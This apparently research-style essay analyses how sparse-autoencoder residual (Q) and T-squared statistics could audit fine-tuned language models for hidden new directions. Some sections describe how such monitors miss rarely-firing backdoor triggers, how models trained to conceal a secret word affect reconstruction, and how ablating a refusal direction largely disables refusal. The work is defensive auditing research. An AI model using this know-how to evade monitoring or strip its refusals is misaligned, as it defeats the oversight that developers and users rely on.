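The formula for Q carries over unchanged, as the squared length of the residual. But activations differ greatly in length, so an auditor may prefer to divide by the activation's squared length, or to subtract the base model's Q on the same token:

$$Q = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2, \qquad Q_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\|x\|^2}, \qquad \Delta Q = Q(x_{\text{ft}}) - Q(x_{\text{base}})$$

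Here $x_{\text{ft}}$ and $x_{\text{base}}$ are the fine-tuned and base models' activations for one token in a paired comparison.

The main difficulty for the unpaired versions is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan classed 1.9% of tokens as having unusually long activations. Excluding the model's dominant direction, the SAE's squared error averaged 21,004 on those tokens and 1,167 on ordinary ones. Because the tokens with long activations make up more than 1% of the data, they could determine the 99% limit for raw Q almost by themselves. In GPT-2, however, the errors were smaller on long activations than on ordinary ones.

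Normalising Q makes the same tokens nearly useless in a different way. Qwen's long activations have squared lengths above 8 million, so an error of 21,004 is less than 0.3% of the total. A new direction would need a strength of over 600 to raise the normalised Q on such a token to even 5%, while the typical residual on an ordinary token has a length of about 34.

Averages hide even more error when one direction dominates the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for this model explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of it lies along the dominant direction, and the SAEs missed 33% of the rest. Removing the dominant direction from both the residual and the activation before dividing solves the problem.

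An auditor also has to compute Q in the same units the SAE uses. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 normalise each activation before encoding it. For one of these SAEs, FVU outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the overall FVU in the original units, but 1.03 times in the normalised units. *Gemma Scope* and a similar collection for Llama models also had median ratios near 1, so a large ratio is not universal.

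A paired difference avoids much of this because it compares the two models on the same token. Some tokens are consistently harder to reconstruct than others. Engels and colleagues found that the per-token errors of small SAEs predict those of larger ones well. Subtracting the base model's Q removes this variation and makes the effect of fine-tuning easier to see.

It compares only lengths, however. If $r$ is the base model's residual and $\delta$ is the change that fine-tuning makes to it, then

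$$\Delta Q = \|r+\delta\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = 2\,r^\top\delta + \|\delta\|^2$$

The cross term $2\,r^\top\delta$ can be negative, so $\Delta Q$ can be zero even when the residual changes. For example, if the residual turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1), $\Delta Q$ is zero, but the squared length of the change, $\|\delta\|^2$, is 2. This makes $\|\delta\|^2$ useful alongside $\Delta Q$, but it can't replace $\Delta Q$ because it also grows when the residual shrinks.

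### When the residual overlaps the reconstruction

An SAE's residual need not be perpendicular to its reconstruction, so the squared length of an activation has a term that PCA doesn't need:

$$\|x\|^2 = \|\hat{x}\|^2 + \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + 2\,\hat{x}^\top(x-\hat{x})$$

In TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, training pushes the average overlap between the residual and the decoder's output, after subtracting the constant $b_{dec}$ from that output, towards zero. The average overlap must be zero at the optimum, because otherwise scaling all the feature activations by the same factor could reduce the squared error. Older SAEs were also trained with a penalty on the size of feature activations, which keeps the activations too low and leaves part of each active feature in the residual.

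The result applies to the average over the training data, not to single tokens or to a fine-tuned model, whose activations the SAE was not trained on. Suppose fine-tuning doubles a feature's strength from 2 to 4, but the encoder estimates it as 3.6. The missing 0.4 stays in the residual, along the feature's direction, and adds 0.16 to Q. Reweighting alone has then raised both statistics. How often this happens depends on how well the encoder estimates strengths outside its usual range.

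Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions in *Gemma Scope* are about 10% shorter than the activations. This is not by itself evidence of such an overlap, because a perpendicular projection that missed 19% of the squared length would also be 10% shorter ($0.9^2 = 0.81$).

### What SAE residuals contain

Q works best when the normal residual is unstructured noise, because anything systematic then stands out, but SAE residuals have a lot of structure. Researchers call these residuals "dark matter", though the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the name covers several different quantities.

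Engels and colleagues tried to predict the residual from the activation. They ran the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models and an 8B Llama model on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct, and kept about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

One regression predicted the squared length of the residual, which is Q, and explained 70% to 95% of Q's variation from token to token. Another predicted the whole residual vector and explained 15% to 72% of its variation, depending on the SAE. Larger dictionaries left residuals that were harder to predict.

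It may seem odd that a squared length should be a linear function of anything. Suppose the residual is a sum of features the SAE has not learned, with perpendicular directions $y_i$ of length one. Each has a strength $w_i$ that is either 0 or a fixed value $s_i$. Then $w_i^2 = s_i w_i$, and the squared length is

$$\sum_i w_i^2 = \sum_i s_i w_i = \Big(\sum_i s_i y_i\Big)^\top \sum_i w_i y_i$$

which is linear in the vector itself. If the missing directions are also nearly perpendicular to the rest of the activation, the same weights work on the full activation. Engels and colleagues take the high predictability as a sign that much of the residual consists of ordinary features missing from the dictionary.

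Most of Q's normal variation follows a single direction in activation space, so fine-tuning that moved activations along that direction would raise Q without adding anything new. An auditor could subtract the Q predicted by the regression and monitor only the remainder. The remainder should still show a direction the base model never used, provided the regression puts little weight on directions where the base model hardly varies. This correction is an untested proposal.

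Larger dictionaries would not eliminate the residual. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with about 60 active features, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to FVU as dictionary size grows, and it levels off at 0.186. Adding the best linear prediction of the residual still leaves an FVU of about 0.122, which hardly changes with dictionary size. They suspect that much of this nonlinear part comes from errors in the SAE's features and their strengths, rather than from concepts that a larger dictionary would capture. Consistent with this, a second SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well than one trained on the linearly predictable part, with an FVU of 0.59 against 0.54, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are small, so the two parts probably overlap.

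The SAE's training data also affects what ends up in Q. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes SAEs for Gemma-2-9B that were trained on clinical text. On that text, they left smaller residuals than the general-purpose *Gemma Scope* SAEs, and less of the residual was linearly predictable. An auditor who cares about one subject might therefore get a cleaner Q from a specialised SAE, but worse coverage of other subjects.

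Residuals also affect what the model does. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions and found that this changed the model's next-token predictions much more than random errors of the same length did. He called the SAE's errors pathological. His random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. For a fairer comparison, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, used differences between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. This removed most of the gap, and nearly all of it in layer 6, but the result varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues describe the effect as disappearing, a stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim make.

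Residuals tend to lie in directions that affect the model's output, but Q weights every direction equally. Two fine-tuned models with the same Q could therefore behave very differently, depending on the directions of their residuals.

Some of the residual may contain steps of the model's computation. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary research post on Gemma-2 2B, looks at how the model chooses between singular and plural verbs. Rebuilding this computation from SAE features without the residuals of the main activations badly damaged its performance. One reader suggested that this was simply because later layers fail when they receive activations unlike any they normally see. But inserting residuals from a sentence with the other verb form shifted the model towards that form, which suggests that the residuals contain some information about the sentence.

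### How engineers handled nonlinear models

Process engineers had similar difficulties when they replaced PCA with models that describe curved relations between sensors. One such model, kernel PCA, maps each reading into a much larger space and runs PCA there. The residual is still perpendicular to the reconstruction in that space, so the two charts stay separate. But Q no longer measures error in sensor units, so it is harder to trace an alarm to a particular sensor. *SPECTRA* (2026), a system for detecting anomalies in structures, uses kernel PCA and gives the two statistics their usual meanings.

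Duma, Jorry and colleagues (2025) show why engineers accept the complication in *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*. In the Tennessee Eastman process, ordinary PCA charts barely register a sudden change in the temperature of one feed, and adding components doesn't help. Kernel PCA detected the change once they had tuned the kernel, but they tuned it with examples of faulty operation, which an auditor looking for an unknown change doesn't have.

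The choice of kernel also affects how variance is split between the modelled and residual spaces that the two charts monitor, as the number of components does in ordinary PCA. Duma, Jorry and colleagues note in a later paper, *Probabilistic multivariate statistical process control via kernel parameter uncertainty propagation* (2026), that a small change in one kernel parameter can shift a lot of variance from one space to the other. They therefore draw many plausible parameter values, compute both statistics for each, and plot the results as a band. An auditor could do the same with several SAEs of different sizes and random starting points.

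Autoencoders are a closer precedent. Zhao (2017), in *Neural Component Analysis for Fault Detection*, argues that autoencoders were less popular than PCA for monitoring because nothing makes their features perpendicular, so the features end up correlated and the model mixes noise with the important patterns. *Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection* (2021) says that such autoencoders can also learn to reproduce anomalies, which would raise Q very little. Correlated features weaken T-squared as well. *MOLA* (2024) gives a geometric example in which a faulty reading looks normal when projected onto overlapping features but falls outside the normal range when projected onto perpendicular ones.

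Zhao's remedy keeps a nonlinear encoder $g(x)$ but requires the decoder's directions to be perpendicular unit vectors. Training alternates between adjusting the encoder with the decoder fixed and solving for the best such decoder with the encoder fixed. Zhao then computes T-squared from the full covariance of the features and Q from the reconstruction error. *A novel fault detection and diagnosis approach based on orthogonal autoencoders* instead proposes a training penalty that discourages correlations between features, so that their covariance matrix has an inverse.

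Neither remedy transfers to an SAE. A space of 3,584 dimensions can contain at most 3,584 mutually perpendicular directions, and an SAE is useful because its decoder has many more. Even perpendicular decoder directions don't guarantee a residual perpendicular to them. If Zhao's encoder misestimates a feature's strength, the error stays in the residual along that feature's direction, as it does in an SAE.

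*Dynamic fault detection and diagnosis of industrial alkaline water electrolyzer process* (2024) also uses a sparse dictionary, in this case to monitor hydrogen production. For each new reading, the monitor searches for the best combination of dictionary entries whose total strength stays below a fixed limit, then compares the reconstruction error with a control limit learned from normal data. The search replaces a trained encoder, so it avoids most encoder errors. The problem from the two-direction example remains, because a familiar combination can exceed the strength limit and a new direction can fit within it.

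### Running PCA on the activations instead

An auditor could avoid all these problems by fitting PCA to the base model's activations. The residual space would be well defined, the residual perpendicular and T-squared easy to compute. The usual argument for an SAE is that it reconstructs activations much better from the same number of coefficients. Delisle and Tan compared the two at 64 coefficients per token. Their adaptive version of PCA can choose a different set of 64 components for each token. These are the shares of variance outside the dominant direction that each method missed:

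| Model | PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 44% | 21% |

This comparison matters less for monitoring than it seems, because a PCA monitor can use more than 64 components. It could keep 1,000 or 2,000 of Gemma's 3,584, and with enough of them it can match any SAE's error.

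PCA also fits the definition of a new direction better in one respect. It discards the directions along which the base model's activations hardly vary, so a high Q means that the fine-tuned model's activations are moving along those directions. An SAE's Q, however, can rise just because its dictionary lacks a direction the base model used all the time.

But PCA can't detect a new direction that lies within the space it retains. In the two-direction example, normal activations vary in both dimensions, so a PCA monitor that keeps both components gives (0.6, 0.8) a Q of zero, as the SAE does when two features are allowed. A large model that packs many concepts into the same dimensions probably has few unused directions, so PCA's Q would detect little. A principal component also rarely corresponds to one readable concept, so a T-squared alarm would give little indication of what had changed.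 The PCA charts take almost no compute, though, so an SAE monitor is worth its added complexity only if it outperforms them.

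## What each combination of alarms can and cannot show

The hypothesis assigns reweighting to T-squared and new directions to Q. The part about Q depends on three premises:

1. The SAE captures what the base model represents.
2. Reweighting leaves the residual unchanged.
3. A new direction enlarges the residual.

If the first two are true, only a new direction can raise Q, so a Q alarm means fine-tuning added one. If the third is true, fine-tuning that doesn't raise Q added no new direction. A monitor could be reliable for one of these conclusions and not the other.

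All three premises have exceptions, so each of the four possible results has at least one explanation that should interest an auditor and at least one that is probably innocent:

| Alarms | Interesting explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Fine-tuning added a direction that the dictionary can imitate, or one that rarely fires | Fine-tuning changed little |
| T-squared only | The model uses existing features for a new purpose | A few rare features fire slightly more often |
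| Q only | Fine-tuning added a direction | The model makes more use of a harmless concept that the SAE never learned |
| Both | Fine-tuning added a direction and changed how existing features fire | Every activation became longer |

### Familiar features that raise Q

A TopK SAE that allows 60 active features can exactly rebuild an activation that the base model makes from 60 known, equally strong, mutually perpendicular features. If fine-tuning makes the model use 70 such features at once, the SAE has to drop ten, and a seventh of the activation's squared length ends up in the residual. Q then rises even though every direction is in the dictionary. A JumpReLU SAE could keep all 70, so running both kinds would help distinguish an activation with too many known features from one with a new direction.

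Activations can also become longer without changing direction. If fine-tuning multiplies an activation by 1.2, a TopK SAE without constant terms picks the same features and makes each 1.2 times as strong. The residual is also 1.2 times as long, so raw Q rises by 44%. T-squared usually rises as well, because strong features move further from their averages. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a related problem in training SAEs for six language models. The squared error grows with the square of the activations' scale while the sparsity penalty grows only in proportion to it, so models with larger activations need a larger penalty. Dividing Q by the activation's squared length removes most of the increase in Q, but may not remove all of it, because constant terms and JumpReLU thresholds don't scale with the activation.

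The most damaging exception is probably a direction that the base model used but the SAE missed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and many of them very rare. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features, and all four explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, while the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

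Twenty active directions in 100 dimensions is far more crowded than 60 in Gemma's 3,584, so these percentages may be too pessimistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, provide a less crowded test, with 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. They recommend giving the SAE only 4,096 features, arguing that language models have more concepts than any SAE can represent. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs this way. Pairing each learned direction with a different true one gave average cosine similarities from 0.56 to 0.79, so even the directions these SAEs learned were often only approximately right.

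Narrow fine-tuning is likely to make rare concepts common. If an insurer fine-tunes a model on claims about flooded basements, the model will start to heavily use directions that the base model used only occasionally. This is reweighting, but it raises Q if the SAE has no features for those directions.

An auditor could find the direction along which the residual grew and check whether it is new by measuring how much the base model's activations vary along it. This measurement should use text on the subject the direction relates to. For example, if the base model uses the direction only for flooded basements, the direction could look new on a general sample of web pages.

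### New directions that Q misses

A quiet Q chart is reassuring only if the dictionary can't reconstruct new directions, and Korznikov and colleagues give some reason to think it might. They trained SAEs on real language-model activations but forced each feature's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. These SAEs explained about 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for SAEs that could learn any direction. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without containing the model's own directions.

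The constraint is looser than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a real feature. The encoders were also trained on the kind of activations they had to reconstruct, whereas a base-model SAE was not trained on a new direction. This is therefore only indirect evidence that an SAE would approximate such a direction.

A better encoder could make it easier for old features to imitate a new direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which repeatedly choose the feature that best fits whatever remains. When the same number of true directions had to share fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true directions less well. An auditor might use this search to shrink the ordinary residual, but it could also hide a new direction among overlapping old ones.

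One measurement on real adapters seems to support the third premise. Prasanth K subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and passed the differences through *Gemma Scope* SAEs. In all 24 combinations of adapter rank and layer, the reconstruction error was between 1.13 and 2.46 times as long as the difference. It looks like the SAEs completely failed to represent what the adapters added.

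These SAEs learned to reconstruct whole activations, and they add the same constant vector to every output. If an SAE returned the same vector of length $c$ for every difference, and that vector was perpendicular to a difference of length $d$, the relative error would be $\sqrt{1 + c^2/d^2}$. At layer 5, the average differences for the four adapters have lengths between 18.1 and 22.3, and their errors all fit a value of $c$ between 41 and 42. The fit is nearly as good at layer 10, but the errors at layer 32 don't follow this pattern. At least at layers 5 and 10, the SAEs may therefore have been returning almost the same output regardless of what the adapters had done. The premise could be tested directly by passing both models' activations through the SAE and comparing the two residuals.

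Q can also miss a new direction that the dictionary can't represent at all, if the direction rarely fires. Suppose it appears on one token in 10,000, perhaps after a secret trigger phrase, with half the length of the activation. If Q is measured as a share of the base activation's squared length, it rises by 0.25 on that token. If Q ordinarily has a standard deviation of 0.05 across tokens, that five-standard-deviation rise is easy to see. But the average over all tokens rises by only 0.000025, and an auditor would need 36 million tokens to distinguish that from chance. Charting individual tokens works much better, since a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one case, but only if ordinary tokens very rarely produce a Q that high. Neither averaging nor charting helps if the trigger never occurs in the auditor's text.

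### Old directions with new purposes

Q should not raise an alarm when fine-tuning gives an existing direction a new use, so an auditor who looked only for new directions would miss the change. Some of the most important changes may be of this kind. Galichin and colleagues report that *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) identifies a direction in base models that makes them backtrack while reasoning, and that reasoning training amplifies it. They also cite work on "misaligned persona" features, which exist in base models and grow stronger when developers fine-tune on harmful content. The resulting models behave badly on subjects well beyond that of the training data.

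Galichin and colleagues use refusal in Gemma-2-2B as their example. They computed the refusal direction, which separates the chat model's activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones, then tried to rebuild it from 64 features of a base-model SAE. The features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model gave a reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for those that responded most in the base model. The two sets shared only five features. Removing the better reconstruction from the chat model's activations cut the model's rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%.

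They conclude that chat training put existing features to a new use. The intervention is good evidence that these features matter for refusal, but a cosine of 0.51 leaves 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained. The rest could lie along other features, directions the SAE missed, or new directions. Refusal training might therefore raise Q as well as T-squared.

Galichin and colleagues' broader argument has a similar gap. On 13 to 17% of tokens, the base and chat activations have a cosine similarity below 0.9, and largely different features fire in the two models. The researchers infer that training reassigned old features, because the SAE's reconstructions are only slightly worse for chat models on average. But that average covers all tokens, and if the whole deterioration fell on the tokens that changed most, it would be roughly six to eight times larger there. On those tokens,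 the residual's squared length is 30 to 70% of the squared length of the change between the models, so something new could account for a substantial part of the change.

### How small a change could raise an alarm

Suppose fine-tuning adds a component 5% as long as the base model's activation, and the dictionary can't explain any of it. As a share of the activation's squared length, Q rises by $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. Suppose also that this share normally averages 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between tokens. On a single token, the increase is a twentieth of a standard deviation, which nobody would notice. The standard error of an average over $n$ tokens is $0.05/\sqrt{n}$, so the increase reaches three standard errors when

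$$n = \left(\frac{3 \times 0.05}{0.0025}\right)^2 = 3{,}600$$

A baseline of 0.20 is realistic, but the standard deviation is just a round number chosen for illustration. The calculation also assumes that:

- the new direction fires on every token
- it is perpendicular to the ordinary residual
- the auditor divides both models' Q by the base activation's squared length
- the tokens are independent
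- the auditor knows the base model's average exactly
- harmless fine-tuning would not change Q

The first assumption matters most. The number of tokens needed grows with the inverse square of how often the direction fires, and with the inverse fourth power of its length:

| Length of new component | Fires on every token | Fires on 10% | Fires on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of activation | 3,600 | 360,000 | 36 million |
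| 10% of activation | 225 | 22,500 | 2.25 million |
| 20% of activation | 14 | 1,400 | 141,000 |

The second assumption is fragile because the ordinary residual is much longer than the new component. With a baseline of 0.20, the residual is 45% as long as the activation. If the new component points slightly against the residual, with an average cosine of −0.056, Q doesn't rise. An equally slight alignment with the residual would double the increase. Random directions in 3,584 dimensions usually have cosines within about 0.03 of zero, but neither SAE residuals nor the effects of fine-tuning are random.

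Dividing by the fine-tuned activation's own squared length, which is slightly larger, reduces the increase to 0.0020 and raises the number of tokens needed to about 5,700. Raw Q is worse, because lengthening the activations by just 0.6% would increase it as much as the new direction does.

Tokens from the same document are not independent either. If each document has 1,000 tokens and the values of Q within a document have a correlation of only 0.02, the auditor needs about 76,000 tokens from 76 documents. That still takes little compute, but using 3,600 tokens from four documents would make the auditor overconfident.

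How many tokens a paired comparison saves depends on how closely the two models' values of Q are correlated. If the correlation is $\rho$ and both have the same standard deviation $s$, the difference on each token has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. The auditor no longer has to know the base model's average in advance:

| Comparison | Standard deviation of the difference | Tokens needed from each model |
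|---|---|---|
| Different tokens for each model | 0.071 | 7,200 |
| Same tokens, correlation 0.5 | 0.050 | 3,600 |
| Same tokens, correlation 0.95 | 0.016 | 360 |
| Same tokens, correlation 0.99 | 0.007 | 72 |

The correlation is probably high after light fine-tuning, because Engels and colleagues could predict most of Q's variation from the activation, and light fine-tuning changes most activations only slightly. It should be lower on the tokens whose activations change most, which are the ones an auditor cares about.

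Pairing doesn't help with the last assumption. If harmless fine-tuned models typically differ from one another by 0.005, an increase of 0.0025 is unremarkable no matter how precisely the auditor measures it.

### An experiment with known answers

The best test of the hypothesis would be to build fine-tuned models in which the experimenter knows whether there is a new direction. The nearest real case is from image classification. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, fine-tuned the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. One version used a penalty that discourages changes outside the base model's SAE dictionary. The penalty is the squared length of the change in the residual (the change in representation minus the change in reconstruction), so the training directly suppressed a paired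 version of Q. A second penalty discouraged features that were inactive in the base model.

| Model | FVU of base SAE | Share of features kept | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.22 | 1.00 | 68.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 | 81.3% |
| Penalty on any change | 0.23 | 0.67 | 82.8% |
| Penalty on changes outside the dictionary | 0.25 | 0.78 | 82.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the SAE useless, while confining the model to the dictionary kept FVU low, as the hypothesis predicts. But penalizing any change, without regard to the dictionary, kept FVU slightly lower still, so the size of the change may explain the result as well as its direction does. The three fine-tuned models classified images about equally well, so most of the increase in FVU after ordinary fine-tuning came from changes the task didn't require. A large Q alarm may often reflect such unnecessary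 changes.

A better experiment would compare two groups of adapters on a language model, matched for size of change and task loss. Each adapter would add its output directly to the activation at one layer. The experimenter would measure T-squared and Q at that layer, because later layers would mix the added directions with others.

In the first group, the adapters could write only to chosen dictionary directions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*. They picked SAE features that respond differently to safe and unsafe answers, and used those features' directions to initialise the LoRA matrix $B$, which determines which directions an adapter can write to. Training can then move $B$ away from the chosen directions, so the experiment would need to freeze $B$. The adapter should also add only positive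 amounts of each direction, because feature activations can't be negative.

In the second group, $B$ would contain a planted direction that the dictionary explains poorly and the base model hardly uses. The experimenter could find one by adding candidate directions to base activations and checking which ones raise Q the most. It may be hard to match the groups for task loss, because a frozen $B$ limits what an adapter can learn and some directions will suit the task better than others.

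With control limits set on separate harmless adapters, the results would fill a two-by-two table:

| What the adapter could write to | Q alarm | No Q alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Planted direction | New direction detected | New direction missed |
| Dictionary directions | Reweighting mistaken for a new direction | Reweighting correctly recognised |

Forty adapters in each group would give only rough estimates of the error rates. Even if none of the 40 dictionary adapters raised a Q alarm, the true error rate could be as high as about 7%.

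The experiment would mainly test the second premise and the sensitivity of Q, so even good results would not settle the first and third premises. Those two are true by design, because the experimenter chose one set of directions because the dictionary contains them and the other because it doesn't. Testing them requires more groups. In one, adapters would write to a direction that the base model uses often but the SAE missed. In another, the planted directions would range from poorly explained to well explained, to show how quickly detection gets worse as imitation gets easier.

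A group with no real change would also be useful. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a method that trains a shared dictionary on both models, includes such a check and reports no spurious signals. However, its comparison of methods counts a failure to find any feature that affects the behaviour as a false positive, which would be a missed detection in the table above.

Artificial activations allow a first test that needs fewer resources. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) simulated a pair of models with 2,048 concepts between them, 2.5% of which belonged only to the first model and 2.5% only to the second. It scored shared dictionaries on how many of these exclusive concepts they found and how often they wrongly labelled a feature as exclusive. The shared concepts fire on the same inputs and with the same strength in both simulated models, so the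 simulation cannot test whether a dictionary mistakes reweighting for a new direction.

*SynthSAEBench* could cover the rest with small changes. Chanin already divides its directions into the 4,096 most frequent, which the SAE is assumed to learn, and 12,288 others that serve as negative controls. An experimenter could treat the original activations as the base model and make three altered versions. The first would strengthen some of the frequent directions, the second would make some of the less frequent directions fire more often, and the third would add a new direction. Only the third change should count as new, but the second would probably also raise Q. Training an SAE for this test takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, so an experimenter could repeat the test across many dictionaries before fine-tuning a language model.

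## Base-model dictionaries applied to fine-tuned models

Several groups have run a base model's SAE on a fine-tuned version of the same model, which is most of the work needed to compute Q and T-squared. The reconstruction errors they report are averages of Q. They also compare which features fire before and after fine-tuning, a change T-squared should detect, but they don't scale it by each feature's normal variance. Their conclusions conflict. Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly recombines old features, while Prasanth K argues that LoRA adapters write in directions the base dictionary lacks.

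### How much worse the reconstruction gets

The first tests, in 2024, gave mixed results. SAEs trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model worked almost as well on the chat versions as SAEs trained on the chat versions themselves, after the researchers excluded the fewer than 1% of tokens whose activations had extremely large norms. An SAE trained on the first version of the Gemma 2B base model failed on the corresponding chat model, probably because chat training had changed that model's weights much more than usual.

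A course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, extended these tests to a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics and a Gemma 2B fine-tuned first for chat and then on Python code. It ran each pair of models on about 256,000 tokens of the SAE's own training text:

| | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma 2B, chat and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between base and fine-tuned activations | 0.965 | 0.669 |
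| FVU, base model | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| FVU, fine-tuned model | 0.42 | 11.27 |
| Extra prediction loss from using the reconstruction, base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Extra prediction loss, fine-tuned model | 0.16 | 4.21 |

For the fine-tuned Gemma, the SAE's squared error is 11 times that of always predicting the average activation. An error this large would exceed any control limit on Q, but an auditor would learn from the alarm only that the model had changed a lot.

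The Mistral result is more useful. Q rose by almost a third, yet replacing activations with their reconstructions worsened the model's predictions only slightly more than before. Whatever was added to the residual seems to have mattered little for predicting ordinary text. It might have mattered more for mathematics, which the project didn't test separately.

Galichin and colleagues ran a larger study that separates the effect of the text from the effect of the fine-tuning. They used two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and trained TopK SAEs on the base models at three depths, with 65,536 features and 100 active at a time. They then measured FVU in three settings. Moving the base model from web text to chat conversations raised FVU by about 5 percentage points, and switching to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2 to 3. (The paper writes these simply as percentages,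 but points seems the likelier reading.)

Changing the text affected FVU about twice as much as changing the model. An auditor who compared a base model on web pages with a chat model on conversations would see FVU rise by 7 or 8 points and might attribute all of it to fine-tuning. A paired comparison avoids this mistake by running both models on the same text.

The Qwen models barely changed in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's original training data. If they are right, the normal effect of the same kind of fine-tuning on Q can differ greatly between model families.

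They also trained SAEs directly on the chat models, and these did about 9 points better than the transferred ones. Some of this gap would probably remain even if chat training had changed nothing, because the chat SAEs had also learned from chat text. One could measure that part by training an SAE on the base model's activations for chat text.

Fine-tuning can make activations simpler, which also complicates comparisons between SAEs fitted to different models. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) adapted *Gemma Scope* SAEs to Gemma-2-2B and to a version fine-tuned to recognise AI-written text. At layer 22, the SAE for the original model used 74 features per token and had an FVU of 0.138, while the SAE for the detector used 7 and had an FVU of 0.052. A refitted SAE may therefore have a low FVU more because the new activations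 are simpler than because it captures what the old dictionary missed.

### When the reconstruction passes through text

Reconstruction can improve after fine-tuning, according to evidence from natural language autoencoders. One network in the autoencoder describes an activation in a few phrases, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The error plays the same role as an SAE's residual, but the activation is represented by text instead of features from a fixed dictionary.

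Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested four of these tools on fine-tuned versions of the models they were built for. For each model they had 20 versions trained to conceal a secret word, such as "moon" or "leaf". They used ten neutral prompts and ten that tried to extract the word, and took activations at four points in each prompt. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved each activation, as a squared distance divided by the base model's normal variance. In the table below, a positive change in FVU means a worse reconstruction:

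| Model | Shift, neutral prompts | Change in FVU, neutral prompts | Shift, secret-word prompts | Change in FVU, secret-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | −0.091 | 0.300 | −0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | −0.045 | 0.263 | +0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | −0.048 | 0.516 | +0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | +0.075 | 0.720 | +0.309 |

Llama-3.3-70B is the exception. Its activations shifted the most, but that doesn't fully explain the result, since Gemma-3-27B's activations also shifted a lot and its dictionary still fit almost as well as before. Llama's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose by about 0.28 per unit of shift, compared with 0.10 or less for the Gemma models, while Qwen showed no relationship between the two. Llama's dictionary also explained more variance to begin with, and even after its worst losses it explained about as much as Qwen's did before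 fine-tuning.

These results fit the hypothesis poorly. The base models could certainly represent the word "moon" already, so training a model to hide it seems to be reweighting, which shouldn't raise Q. A version of Q computed with these tools would have risen sharply for Llama and fallen for Qwen. Hiding the word may have required something new in Llama, but it seems at least as likely that Llama's tool works poorly when familiar content appears in unfamiliar amounts.

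The increase in FVU also depends on the prompts. Llama's FVU rose only a quarter as much on neutral prompts as on prompts about the secret word. An auditor who doesn't know the purpose of the fine-tuning can't easily choose the prompts that raise FVU most.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which had received much more additional training, on 5.5 trillion tokens of mostly code. The original tool no longer worked on it at all.

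### How much the active features change

Galichin and colleagues argue for re-use mainly from the web-text tokens whose base and chat activations have a cosine similarity below 0.9. The 30 to 70% range given earlier is the explained ratio for these tokens, which is the SAE's squared error on the chat activation divided by the squared distance between the base and chat activations. A ratio below 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is.

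The filter makes a low ratio easier to get. If two activations have equal length and a cosine of $c$, their squared distance is $2(1-c)$ times their squared length. With $c$ below 0.9, the denominator is more than 0.2 times the squared length. An SAE that missed 15% of the squared length, an ordinary amount, would therefore score below 0.75 on every such token. The result mostly shows that the SAE's error on changed tokens stays within a fairly normal range, which is still mild evidence against a large new component.

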